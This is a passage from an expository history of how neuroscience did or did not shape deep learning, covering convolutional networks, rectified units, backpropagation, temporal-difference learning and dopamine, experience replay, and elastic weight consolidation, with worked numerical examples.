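The perceptron's random wiring had little basis in the anatomy of vision. Convolutional networks drew on that anatomy much more, starting with experiments by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel. From the late 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats while showing the animals patterns of light. They looked for each cell's receptive field, the region of the visual scene where light affects the cell's firing.

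The cells Hubel and Wiesel named simple cells had receptive fields with separate excitatory and inhibitory regions, often a narrow strip flanked by regions of the opposite kind. Such a cell responds best to a bar or edge at one angle and in one place. Complex cells also preferred a certain angle but tolerated some change in position. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different places, and fires if any of them does. They also described "hypercomplex" cells with more elaborate preferences and arranged all these types in a hierarchy.

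In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) built a network on this plan at the research laboratories of NHK, the Japanese broadcaster. He wanted to solve an engineering problem with his earlier network, the cognitron, which could learn to recognise a pattern but treated the same pattern in a new position as a different one. He also hoped that a working network would provide clues about the brain. He wrote that its structure was "suggested by that of the visual nervous system of the vertebrate", and he matched its layers one by one to the stages of Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy.

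The neocognitron alternates two kinds of layer. S-cells, which correspond to simple cells, each receive input from a small area of the previous layer and respond to a particular local pattern. C-cells, which correspond to complex cells, each receive input from a group of S-cells that detect the same pattern at neighbouring positions. A small movement of the image changes which S-cell responds but leaves the C-cell active. As the pair of layers is repeated, the cells respond to larger and more complicated patterns and become less sensitive to position. Each C-cell in the last layer receives input, through the earlier layers, from the whole image.

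An S-cell sets excitation against inhibition by division. If e is the total excitation and h the total inhibition, its output is proportional to

max(0, (1 + e)/(1 + h) − 1)

With e = 2 and h = 0.5, this is 3/1.5 − 1 = 1. With e = 0.5 and h = 2, it is 1.5/3 − 1 = −0.5, so the output is zero.

Fukushima arranged the S-cells in sheets called planes and gave every cell in a plane the same input weights, shifted to its own position. The network learned without labels. For each image, it selected strongly responding S-cells, at most one per plane, and strengthened their active inputs. It then made the same changes to every other cell in each selected cell's plane.

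Fukushima acknowledged that Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy could not be right in its original form, because some complex cells receive signals directly from the relay station between the eye and the cortex. He kept it as a description of the main flow of information. Hubel and Wiesel had not described the stages beyond hypercomplex cells, so he extended the hierarchy using recordings from a higher visual area in monkeys, where some cells responded to shapes such as the silhouette of a monkey's hand almost regardless of position or size.

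Fukushima's alternating layers are as strong a case of neuroscience's influence as deep learning offers. He modeled them on the cells Hubel and Wiesel had found, each of which responded to only part of a scene and some of which tolerated shifts in a stimulus's position.

### Convolution and the network of 1989

Sliding one set of weights across an image is an operation called convolution. For an image x and a 5×5 filter w, the output at row i and column j is

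y(i, j) = b + Σᵤ Σᵥ w(u, v) · x(i + u, j + v)

where u and v each run from 0 to 4 and b is a constant. The network then applies a nonlinear function to y. The full sheet of outputs, one for each position, is a feature map, and it corresponds to one of Fukushima's planes.

A one-dimensional example shows why this helps with shifts. A filter with weights −1 and 1 detects a step from dark to light. On the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 its outputs are 0, 1, 0, 0. If the step moves one place to the left, the row is 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and the outputs are 1, 0, 0, 0, so the response moves with the edge. A pooling layer then merges neighbouring outputs, as C-cells do. Averaging each pair gives 0.5, 0 for both rows, so the next layer receives the same input. But if the original step moved one place to the right, the response would fall into the other pair, so one round of pooling gives only limited tolerance to shifts.

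Sharing weights also greatly reduces the number of weights needed. A 5×5 filter fits on a 32×32 image in 28×28 = 784 positions. If each position had a unit connected to all 1,024 pixels, the feature map would need 802,816 weights, not counting the constants. Restricting each unit to its own 5×5 patch reduces this to 784 × 25 = 19,600. If all the units share one filter, the map needs only 25 weights.

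Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories combined this structure with backpropagation. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network trained on postal codes from mail that passed through Buffalo, New York. Its first layer had four feature maps of 24×24 units, with each unit taking input from a 5×5 patch. A second layer averaged blocks of four units, which halved the resolution in each direction. Another pair of layers repeated the two steps with twelve maps, and ten output units represented the ten digits. The first layer had 59,904 connections but only 104 independent weights, and the whole network had 98,442 connections and 2,578 independent weights.

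After 30 passes through the training set, which took about three days on a workstation, the network misclassified 3.4% of the test digits. The Postal Service could reduce the error rate on handwritten digits to 1% by rejecting the 9% with the least certain classifications. The researchers had trimmed the network from a larger one using a method they jokingly named Optimal Brain Damage, which calculates how much each weight matters to the network's error and removes the unimportant ones.

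Le Cun and colleagues justified the design by arguing that a network with too many adjustable weights will generalise badly, so the designer should build in what is already known about images. Shapes consist of local features, and a detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful elsewhere. The abstract of a companion article, *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), makes the same point more generally, recommending "constraints from the task domain".

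Le Cun and colleagues acknowledged biology only indirectly. They called the alternation of feature maps and averaging layers "reminiscent of the Neocognitron architecture", with the notable difference that their network learned by backpropagation, and they did not cite Hubel and Wiesel. Biology probably had some influence on their network through Fukushima's engineering design, since they knew his work and their layers follow the same order as his, although "reminiscent" could also describe a likeness noticed afterwards. By 1989, each feature of that design also had a justification that did not mention brains.

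### Where weight sharing came from

The convolution itself is less clearly based on biology than the alternating layers are. Etter (*The brain as a blueprint*, 2025) writes that convolutional networks take "a direct inspiration" from the hierarchy of the visual system by using convolutions. Gershman agrees that studies of vision inspired these networks, but objects that weight sharing contradicted Hubel and Wiesel's data from the start.

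Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 paper described simple cells with very different receptive fields. Some had long, narrow centres and broad flanks, some had large centres and slit-shaped flanks, some were lopsided, and some had only two regions side by side. The fields were 4 to 10 degrees wide, a large range given that the area of sharpest vision covers about one degree. Cells also varied in properties that the neocognitron left out. For example, of the cells tested for eye preference, 36 responded to only one eye and nine to either. Gershman concludes that this study alone made identical, shifted receptive fields biologically doubtful.

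Variety among receptive fields does not by itself contradict weight sharing, because a convolutional network also has many kinds of detector, one for each feature map, and these can differ as much as training requires. Weight sharing fails as a description of the cortex only if cells of the same kind differ from place to place. Gershman's better evidence is a 1974 study in which Hubel and Wiesel found that receptive fields grow larger with distance from the centre of gaze, so a cell at the edge of vision is not a shifted copy of a cell at the centre. Fukushima did not cite that study, though it came out six years before his paper.

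Hubel and Wiesel's theory required some repetition, because a complex cell can tolerate shifts only if it receives signals from several simple cells that detect roughly the same thing in different places. Fukushima turned this rough, local repetition into exact copies across the whole image. He described the step as a hypothesis and wrote that it was "not known" whether synapses in a real nervous system develop in this way. The best support he could find was that in fish and amphibians, nerve fibres from the eye grow back to the brain in an orderly arrangement after injury. This shows that fibres can preserve the layout of an image, but not that cells in different places end up with equal synapses.

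Weight sharing is also hard to reconcile with how the brain learns. As far as anyone knows, a synapse changes according to signals available near it, and the brain has no obvious way to give hundreds of distant synapses the same strength. This kind of constraint led Ott, Linstead and colleagues (2020) to question whether image networks should share weights at all.

Engineers also had reasons to share weights that didn't depend on neuroscience. Le Cun and colleagues credited the technique to a 1986 chapter by David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams, as did LeCun and Bengio in *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*. As cybertronai's *T-C discrimination* explains, one task in that chapter was to tell a T from a C wherever it appeared on a small grid, and the network slid a single 3×3 receptive field across the whole grid. In the late 1980s, Alex Waibel and others built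 time-delay networks for speech, which apply the same weights at successive moments of a recording because a given speech sound can occur early or late.

The savings calculated above give a rough way to divide the credit. Local receptive fields, which Hubel and Wiesel observed, reduce the number of weights from 802,816 to 19,600, and exact weight sharing, which they did not observe, reduces it further to 25. Gershman points out that exact sharing, though biologically implausible, turned out to be of great practical importance. Convolutional networks did take local detectors, pooling and a hierarchy of stages from neuroscience, but their shared filters are not a discovery about the brain.

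### Rectified units, max pooling and response normalisation

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet image recognition competition with a convolutional network now known as AlexNet. It was much larger than the 1989 network and used three components that writers often compare to the brain.

The rectified linear unit applies the function max(0, x) to its sum, as in the two-weight example above. Fukushima used this function in 1969 in a network for extracting visual features, and the neocognitron's S-cells also used it. xcorr's *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021) lists it among the neocognitron's modern features, along with parallel feature maps and shared weights. Fukushima had a biological reason for using it, since a cell's output in his model represents a real neuron's firing rate, which cannot be negative.

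This line of descent broke when Le Cun and colleagues used a "squashing function", an S-shaped curve whose outputs ran from about −1 to 1, although firing rates cannot be negative. Several groups later reintroduced rectified units. In 2000 Richard Hahnloser and colleagues used rectification in an electronic circuit modelled on the cortex. In 2010 Vinod Nair and Hinton derived it statistically, as an approximation to a large group of on-off units with the same weights but different thresholds. A year later Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Yoshua Bengio argued for it partly on biological grounds, noting that real neurons respond in one direction only and that few of them are active at once. They also showed that deep networks of rectified units trained well.

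The rectified unit spread largely because it made training easier. As the error signal passes back through the layers, backpropagation multiplies it by the slope of each unit's function. The slope of the logistic function, a common S-shaped curve, is never more than 1/4, so leaving the weights aside, five layers shrink the signal to at most (1/4)⁵, or about a thousandth, of its original size. An active rectified unit has a slope of 1. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that a small network with rectified units reached a given training error six times faster than one with S-shaped units. Biology contributed to the history of this function at least twice, but a mathematician looking for a nonlinear function that is easy to compute and has a steady slope could have chosen it without knowing any biology.

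Max pooling passes on the largest value in a group of neighbouring units. Fukushima wanted a C-cell to behave similarly, responding strongly whenever at least one of its S-cells did. But he calculated the response with a weighted sum that levelled off at high values, and Le Cun and colleagues used an average. An average may not distinguish several weak signals from one strong one. For example, three outputs of 0.3 have the same average as outputs of 0.9, 0 and 0, though only the second group contains a clear detection. The maximum is 0.3 for the first group and 0.9 for the second.

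The best-known neuroscientific argument for max pooling came from Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio, who proposed in 1999 that some cells in the visual cortex compute something close to a maximum. Kouichi Yamaguchi and colleagues had already applied max pooling to speech recognition in 1990, and John Weng and colleagues had applied it to images in 1992. The 1999 theory therefore cannot have inspired the method, though it may have encouraged people to keep using it. Fukushima modeled pooling itself on complex cells, but the choice of the maximum has at least one origin in engineering.

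Response normalisation has the most explicit biological credit of the three. It is the same lateral inhibition that Hinton's group used in the dropout paper, and it acts between units at the same position in neighbouring feature maps:

normalised output = a / (k + α Σ a²)^β

Here a is the unit's own output, the sum runs over the unit and its neighbours, and k, α and β are constants. Krizhevsky and colleagues also said real neurons inspired the idea. The neocognitron had used inhibition by division decades earlier.

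Normalisation lowered AlexNet's error rate by a little over one percentage point. Two years later Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford tried it in a deeper network, found no improvement on ImageNet, and left it out of their other networks because it used extra memory and time. Most later designs omitted it too. From 2015 many used batch normalisation instead, which rescales each unit's activations using their average and spread over a batch of training examples. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it to make training faster and more stable.

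## Learning rules: backpropagation, reward learning and replay

Hubel and Wiesel's recordings suggested how to arrange the units of an image network, but not how to change its weights. Fukushima, Rosenblatt and Le Cun's group each used a different learning rule. Deep learning's current rules came mainly from calculus, control engineering and research on animal behaviour.

### Hebb's rule

In 1949 Hebb, whose ideas Rosenblatt drew on, proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), this idea guided neuroscientists' theories of learning for decades. For a weight between two units with activations x and y, the simplest version is

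change in weight = η · x · y

where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If x is 2, y is 0.5 and η is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1. The rule is attractive as biology because both activations are available at the synapse. But Hebb was guessing. Only in 1973 did Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo report that synapses in a rabbit's hippocampus, a region important for memory, stayed stronger for hours after intense stimulation.

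Hebb's rule contains no term for error, so it can't correct neurons deep in a large network when they contribute to a mistake. Paul Werbos, who later devised a version of backpropagation, found a more basic fault when he tried to build on Hebb's book in the 1960s. He explains in *Using ADP to Understand and Replicate Brain Intelligence* that the rule essentially calculates correlations, which are enough for an associative memory but not for good predictions.

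Suppose, for example, that a unit has two inputs, each 1 or −1, that agree three times out of four, and that the right output always equals the first input. During training, an experimenter holds the unit at the right output. The product of input and output is then always 1 for the first input. For the second, it is 1 three-quarters of the time and −1 otherwise, which averages 0.5. Hebb's rule therefore gives the second input half as much weight as the first, though its correct weight is zero. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the inputs 1 and −1 produce 0.5 instead of 1. A rule that corrects errors would keep adjusting the weights until the second one reached zero.

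### Backpropagation in a two-layer network

Correcting errors is harder when a network has hidden units, because nobody supplies the right activations for them. Backpropagation solves this by calculating how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly.

An example network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The hidden units replace negative sums with zero, and the output is a weighted sum. The inputs are 1 and 2, and the correct output is 1.

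- First hidden unit: 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.0
- Second hidden unit: 1 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5
- Output: 0.6 × 1.0 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4

If the error is half the squared difference between the output and the right answer, its slope with respect to the output is the output minus the right answer, here 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. The slope is negative, so raising the output would lower the error.

A hidden unit affects the output in proportion to the weight between them. The slope for the first hidden unit is therefore −0.6 × 0.6 = −0.36, and for the second it is −0.6 × −0.4 = 0.24. The first unit should become more active and the second less. To get the slope for any weight, multiply the slope for the unit it leads to by the activation it carries. Each weight then moves by a tenth of its slope, in the direction that lowers the error:

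| Weight | Old value | Slope | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input to first hidden unit | 0.5 | −0.36 | 0.536 |
| Second input to first hidden unit | 0.25 | −0.72 | 0.322 |
| First input to second hidden unit | 1 | 0.24 | 0.976 |
| Second input to second hidden unit | −0.25 | 0.48 | −0.298 |
| First hidden unit to output | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.66 |
| Second hidden unit to output | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.37 |

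With the new weights the output is about 0.64, so one step has removed more than a third of the shortfall. In a deeper network the same calculation repeats layer by layer. If eⱼ is the slope for the sum that enters unit j, then

eⱼ = f′(sⱼ) · Σₖ wⱼₖ eₖ

where f′(sⱼ) is the slope of the unit's own function (1 for an active rectified unit), k runs over the units that j feeds, and wⱼₖ is the weight from j to k. This is the chain rule of calculus, applied from the output backwards.

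The order matters because it saves computation. Changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network would give the same slopes, but a million weights would need a million extra runs. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, quotes the mathematician Philip Wolfe, who observed in 1982 that computing a function and all its slopes together, if done carefully, usually takes only about 1.5 times as much computation as the function alone. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, built a learning machine that estimated one slope per cycle, and according to Werbos it never learned efficiently.

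### Control theory and automatic differentiation

Engineers had used this calculation since about 1960 for problems unrelated to neural networks. Liu's *backstory of backpropagation* gives the example of a car that must stop at a certain place without wasting fuel. To find how the pedal pressure at each moment affects the final cost, the engineer starts at the end of the journey and works back through time. Replacing moments with layers and pedal pressures with weights gives backpropagation. Jürgen Schmidhuber's historical survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) traces the method to work by Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson in 1960 and 1961, and notes that Stuart Dreyfus used an efficient version to adjust control parameters in 1973.

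Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, described the general procedure in his 1970 master's thesis. He wanted to know how small rounding errors early in a long computation affect the final result, which is the same question as how an early weight affects the output. Griewank, who reinvented the method himself in 1987, lists other inventors who were working on chemical processes and electronic circuits. In 1980, Bert Speelpenning wrote the first program that applied the method automatically to other programs, according to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015). Werbos (2006), in *Backwards Differentiation in AD and Neural Nets*, treats "reverse mode", "full adjoint method" and "backpropagation" as names for the same backwards calculation.

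Many people arrived at backpropagation independently because it follows from the mathematics. None of them needed a finding about brains, and a different discovery about synapses would not have changed the equations.

### Werbos and Freud

Werbos did start from an unusual idea about the brain. In the 2025 blog post *How Freud Gave Us Backpropagation and Links to Jung*, he recalls learning Freud's theories as a boy. Freud had supposed that if experience creates a forward association from neuron A to neuron B, then a chemical "cathexis", or psychic energy, flows backwards from B to A. Werbos turned this into mathematics by making the quantity that flows back a derivative. The strength of the forward association determined how much of it reached A, as the weight of 0.6 does in the example above.

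Werbos has told this story for decades. Liu quotes a version from a 1993 interview, a 2004 mailing-list post, *Freud and traumas*, contains another, and the National Space Society's *Paul Werbos Biography* repeats it. All three seem to rest on Werbos's own word, so the repetition adds little evidence. But he told the 1993 interviewers that his 1968 article already discussed translating Freud into mathematics, which would put the idea on record before his 1974 thesis.

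Werbos gives a second motive in his more technical accounts. In Mind Matters' *Dr. Paul Werbos* (2021), he said he had read a chapter by Minsky about building intelligence through reinforcement learning. By 1967 he had decided that such a system should approximate the Bellman equation, which defines the best course of action over time. His design connected one network that chose actions, one that predicted the world, and one that estimated long-term value. He used backpropagation to calculate the derivatives he needed through all three. The two motives are compatible, since he could have taken the idea of a backward flow from Freud and found a use for it in control theory.

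Freud's theory was speculation about neurons, so it was loose inspiration at most. Recordings of real neurons helped Werbos with a different problem. The output of the standard model neuron jumped from 0 to 1, and a function has no derivative at a jump. Werbos showed Minsky tracings from a physiology textbook in which neurons fired in volleys of varying intensity, and argued that a unit could therefore have a smooth, graded output. By Werbos's account, Minsky replied that "everybody knows a neuron is a 1-0 spike generator" and refused to get involved.

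The engineer Bernard Widrow also missed backpropagation. He spent years trying to train networks with two adjustable layers, and later explained that the method would have failed on his units because their outputs were all or nothing. Liu thinks early researchers most likely missed it through bad luck, and ranks the belief that real neurons send only ones and zeros as the second most likely reason. If that belief was a reason, the all-or-nothing firing of neurons, on which McCulloch and Pitts built their logic, held back the learning rule that networks needed.

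Werbos's committee at Harvard was also unconvinced. He recalls that one member, Larry Ho, doubted the method would work. Some authors now cite Ho and Bryson's 1969 control theory textbook as an early source of backpropagation. Werbos finally got his doctorate by using the method to forecast nationalism and political assimilation.

### Rumelhart and the cognitive psychologists

The version of backpropagation that spread came from a group of psychologists. David Rumelhart and James McClelland wanted to model how people perceive letters and words, and Hinton joined them in the early 1980s. In Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024), McClelland said he had been impressed by recordings from single neurons in the cat's cortex. They made perception look continuous and sensitive to context, unlike manipulating symbols by strict rules. Neuroscience gave him a reason to prefer networks, but it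 didn't provide a rule for training them.

Rumelhart found backpropagation in 1982 by extending a rule that engineers already used for networks with a single adjustable layer. In *Interview with David E. Rumelhart* (Anderson and Rosenfeld, 1993, quoted by Liu), he said that he first pretended the units were linear, worked out the derivatives, and then put the nonlinear functions back. He knew that Rosenblatt had tried to send errors backwards through a network, but thought Rosenblatt had no principled way to do it. In *Geoffrey Hinton on the algorithm powering modern AI*, Hinton told Patel that he had encouraged Rumelhart to define a measure of error and follow its slope downhill. People who studied synaptic learning rules did not usually derive them that way.

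Hinton then neglected backpropagation for several years. He preferred the Boltzmann machine, a network of random on-off units that learns by a local rule, and thought at first that it must be how the brain works. It proved extremely slow, so he asked his students to program backpropagation instead. They refused, partly because real neurons do not send each other precise numbers, and he wrote the program himself in a weekend.

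Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation in *Nature* in 1986. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) reports that Hinton later confirmed many people had invented it before them, and attributes the 1986 paper's success to its use in psychology. One demonstration used two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. The network learned from 100 of the 104 facts about who was related to whom, and answered the other four correctly. One hidden unit learned to distinguish the English from the Italians, and another learned to represent a person's generation, though the input described neither property. This showed psychologists that a network could form its own concepts, which interested them more than an efficient way to compute derivatives.

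### Could a brain use backpropagation?

McClelland said of backpropagation that "no one ever thought it captured an accurate view of how the brain works". The 1986 paper had said that the procedure was not a plausible model of learning in brains. Crick gave the best-known criticism in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), where he called most of the new networks "unrealistic in important respects". He thought it very unlikely that information could travel quickly back along an axon from each synapse to the cell.

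A separate return path would avoid that difficulty but create another, called the weight transport problem. In the example, the signal for the first hidden unit was −0.6 × 0.6, where the second factor was the weight that had carried activation forward. A neuron on the return path would need a synapse of the same strength, and that synapse would have to change to 0.66 when the forward weight did. As with the shared weights of a convolutional network, the brain has no known way to keep the two equal. The network must also keep its original activations while the error signals travel back, whereas activity in the brain flows in both directions at once.

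Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found in 2016 that networks still learned when their backward weights were fixed and random instead of matching the forward weights. Suppose the backward weights in the example are 0.3 and 0.5 instead of 0.6 and −0.4. The signals become −0.18 and −0.30, so the second hidden unit at first moves the wrong way. But whenever the output is too low, this unit becomes more active, and an active unit's outgoing weight rises most. Its forward weight therefore drifts from −0.4 towards positive values, matching the sign of its backward weight. As the forward weights adapt, the signals sent through the random backward weights become useful.

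This works well on small tasks. In 2018 a group that included Lillicrap and Hinton tested it and several alternatives on harder image sets, and all did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. One remedy is to let the backward weights learn too. If a forward weight and its backward counterpart receive the same changes, and both also shrink by 1% at each step, any difference between them shrinks by 1% per step, and they end up equal without any copying. In 2019 Mohamed Akrout and colleagues used this method, among others, to train large image networks almost as well as backpropagation does. Hinton's remark to Patel that no brain-like version scales well to big networks is therefore too strong for image recognition. The method still needs an explanation of how two separate synapses would receive the same changes.

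In a 2020 review, *Backpropagation and the Brain*, Lillicrap, Hinton and colleagues proposed that feedback from higher areas of the cortex could push a neuron's activity towards a better value, rather than send it an error. The synapses could then learn from the change in activity. If a neuron's activity is 1.0 without feedback and 1.1 with it, the difference of 0.1 serves as the error, and it is available inside the cell. The main neurons of the cortex have long dendrites that receive much of this feedback far from the cell body, so a cell might keep feedback separate from the input it gets from lower areas.

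Valerio Francioni and colleagues in Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT tested part of this idea in mice. Their paper, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites*, appeared in February 2026, more than three years after they submitted it, according to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*. A version posted in 2023 describes a task in which each mouse had to rotate a pattern on a screen using only the activity of two small groups of its neurons. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards the target, and activity in the other turned it away. A general reward signal would be the same for both groups, whereas backpropagation requires signals with opposite signs. The researchers compared activity in the neurons' distant dendrites with activity in their cell bodies and found signals related to reward and error whose sign depended on the neuron's group. These signals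 predicted how each neuron's activity changed with learning.

The result is good evidence that the cortex can send individual neurons their own teaching signals. But the recorded neurons controlled the screen directly, which makes them more like output units than hidden units. The experiment therefore does not show that the brain can pass an error back through several layers.

If neuroscientists find backpropagation in the brain, it will be because engineers gave them the idea to look for it. That idea was already influencing biology in 1997, when Mu-ming Poo's group at the University of California, San Diego found that when they weakened a synapse at the output of a hippocampal neuron, the weakening spread back to synapses at its input. Poo told Newswise (1997) that they had purposely named this "back propagation" because it might provide part of the mechanism for the algorithm in a real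 brain.

### Temporal-difference learning

Backpropagation needs some measure of error, and in the examples so far somebody supplied the right answer. An animal or a game-playing program often gets only an occasional reward, long after the actions that earned it. Temporal-difference learning deals with the delay by comparing successive predictions. Let V(s) be the learner's estimate of all the reward it will receive from situation s onwards. When it moves from s to a new situation s′ and receives reward r, its error is

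δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and it adds a fraction of δ to V(s). The number γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. If γ is 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.9² = 0.81 of its value. δ is positive when things go better than the learner expected, whether because a reward arrived or because the prospects improved.

Suppose a monkey hears a tone and, after a pause, gets juice worth 1. In this example, γ is 1, all values start at zero, and each update adds half of δ. The tones come at unpredictable times, so the value of the moments before a tone stays near zero.

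| Trial | δ when the tone starts | δ when the pause starts | δ when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the first trial the juice is unexpected, and it raises the value of the pause to 0.5. On the second, the start of the pause therefore produces a positive error, which raises the value of the tone to 0.25. Over further trials, the error gradually moves from the juice to the tone. If the experimenter withholds the juice once the value of the pause has reached 1, the error when the juice was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

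### Psychology, hedonistic neurons and engineering

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed this method in the late 1970s and the 1980s, and Sutton's 1988 paper gave it a general form. They knew the psychology of conditioning well. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner had proposed that animals learn from the difference between the reward they get and the reward they expected. Their theory explains why an animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that comes on with the tone. But it treated each trial as a single event, so it had trouble with second-order conditioning, in which an animal comes to value a light presented before the trained tone, even when no juice follows. Hassabis and colleagues consider this effect particularly relevant to temporal-difference learning. The temporal-difference formula gives the same result, since the change from light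 to tone produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 without any reward.

Gershman argues that temporal-difference learning owed little to this research on behaviour. Its inventors, Sutton and Barto, published a major paper on conditioning in 1981 and a chapter on it in 1990. Both drew on largely the same experimental results, but only the chapter used temporal-difference learning. If the results had been a powerful source of inspiration, he argues, the method should have appeared in 1981. He thinks Sutton and Barto first had to clarify the engineering problem, and their solution then explained the animals' behaviour. This history does show that the data alone were not enough, but Sutton and Barto may still have needed them, since they could have learned what was missing from a known effect that their first model explained badly.

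Harry Klopf, a researcher for the US Air Force, proposed in 1972 that each neuron seeks excitation and avoids inhibition, much as an animal seeks pleasure and avoids pain. A neuron that fired and then received excitation would strengthen the synapses that had just been active. This was speculation, and no recording had shown that neurons behave that way. Barto and Sutton began to examine Klopf's ideas in a project at the University of Massachusetts, funded by the Air Force. His theory brought them to the subject but did not give them the formula for temporal-difference learning. In their textbook, they credit him with connecting trial-and-error learning to the large body of research on animals, but they judge his theory to be further from temporal-difference learning than a draughts program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM in the 1950s.

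Samuel's program adjusted its evaluation of a position to agree with its evaluation of positions a few moves later. Samuel did not appeal to animal learning. Werbos also claims an engineering precursor to temporal-difference learning. He says the method he proposed in 1971–72 for training his value network was essentially the same, and that he soon found it too slow for large problems.

### Dopamine as a reward prediction error

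The neuroscience usually linked to temporal-difference learning came later. In the early 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from neurons in monkeys' midbrains that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. The neurons fired a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. After training, they responded to the signal that predicted the juice rather than to the juice. When the predicted juice failed to come, they briefly fired less than usual. These three findings correspond, respectively, to the first row of the table, the last row, and the error of −1.

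Peter Dayan and Read Montague recognised the pattern because they already knew the algorithm. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague argued in *Science* that dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error. That was nine years after Sutton's paper, so their finding cannot have inspired the method. This is one of the best examples of an engineering idea explaining puzzling recordings, and it gives engineers the kind of confirmation that Hassabis and colleagues value.

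More direct tests have since supported the explanation. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons just as the rats received a reward they fully expected, and the rats learned about a signal they would otherwise have ignored. But in 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine release in mice better fits a different theory, in which animals look back from a reward to find its cause.

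A later refinement also moved from AI to neuroscience. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind built a learner that estimated the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average. One way to do this is with many value estimates that give different weights to positive errors, when the reward is higher than the estimate, and negative errors, when it is lower. Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. An estimate that weights both kinds of error equally settles at 5. If positive errors count three times as much, the estimate V settles where 3(10 − V) = V, which is 7.5. If negative errors count three times as much, it settles at 2.5. Together the three estimates describe how much the reward varies.

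Dabney and neuroscientists including Naoshige Uchida then looked for this spread in recordings from mice. They reported in 2020 that dopamine neurons had different neutral points, meaning the reward size that a neuron treated as neither better nor worse than expected. Neurons that reacted more strongly to positive errors tended to have higher neutral points, as the algorithm predicts. Without the algorithm, few people would have looked for this pattern.

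### Experience replay

Experience replay stores a learner's experiences and trains on them again later. DeepMind's Atari player, which learned video games from the pixels on the screen, kept a record of up to a million recent steps, each consisting of a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. The program updated its network using small random batches from this record. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so training on them in order would push the weights too far towards whatever was happening at the time. Random batches mix old and new situations, and the program can use each step many times.

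Hassabis and colleagues write that the method was "directly inspired" by theories of how the brain's memory systems interact. In the theory they describe, the hippocampus records an event at once and later replays it, often during sleep, while the cortex learns slowly from the repetitions.

Long-Ji Lin, then at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced experience replay by that name in 1992. The theory of memory systems that Hassabis and colleagues cite dates from 1995, too late to be the source of the method, and most of the interest in replay followed the hippocampal recordings of the mid-1990s. Older theories of the hippocampus existed, but Lin gave engineering reasons. He argued that it was wasteful to use an experience once and throw it away, and that networks forget what they have learned about situations that haven't come up for a while.

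The claim is more plausible for DeepMind's decision to use the method. In its 2015 *Nature* paper on the Atari player, the group called replay a "biologically inspired mechanism" and cited both the 1995 theory and Lin. But when the group first presented the system in 2013, it credited only Lin's work for replay and justified it as a way to break up correlated data. Hassabis and his co-author Dharshan Kumaran, who had both studied the hippocampus, joined as authors for the 2015 paper. They may well have known first-hand that memory research had encouraged the team.

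The memory theory also owed something to AI. As Hassabis and colleagues acknowledge, McClelland and his coauthors proposed it in 1995 partly to solve a known problem of artificial networks, which lose an old task when they learn a new one. They had asked why brains do not have the same problem. Neuroscience and AI therefore share the credit for replay, but there is little evidence that brain research shaped the design used in deep learning. The random sampling and the size of the record were chosen to suit training, and do not copy the way the hippocampus replays events, often in sequence and at high speed.

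Hassabis and colleagues also say that the Atari player improved when it gave priority to replaying highly rewarding events, as the hippocampus seems to do. But the method they cite, which Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced in 2015, gave priority to events with large prediction errors, including outcomes that were worse than predicted. Reward and surprise often coincide, but the resemblance to the hippocampus is looser than they suggest.

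### Elastic weight consolidation

Replay protects old knowledge by training on old examples. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, does so without keeping the examples. After a network has learned task A, it learns task B while a penalty holds the weights that matter for A near their old values. The network minimises

error on B + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

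where θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ\* is its value at the end of task A, Fᵢ measures its importance to A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Suppose λ is 1 and two weights have importances of 10 and 0.1. Moving the first by 0.5 costs ½ × 10 × 0.25 = 1.25, while moving the second by the same amount costs only 0.0125. Task B will mostly use the second.

The penalty comes from Bayesian statistics. If the data for the two tasks are independent once the weights are fixed, the probability of a set of weights in light of both tasks satisfies

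log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

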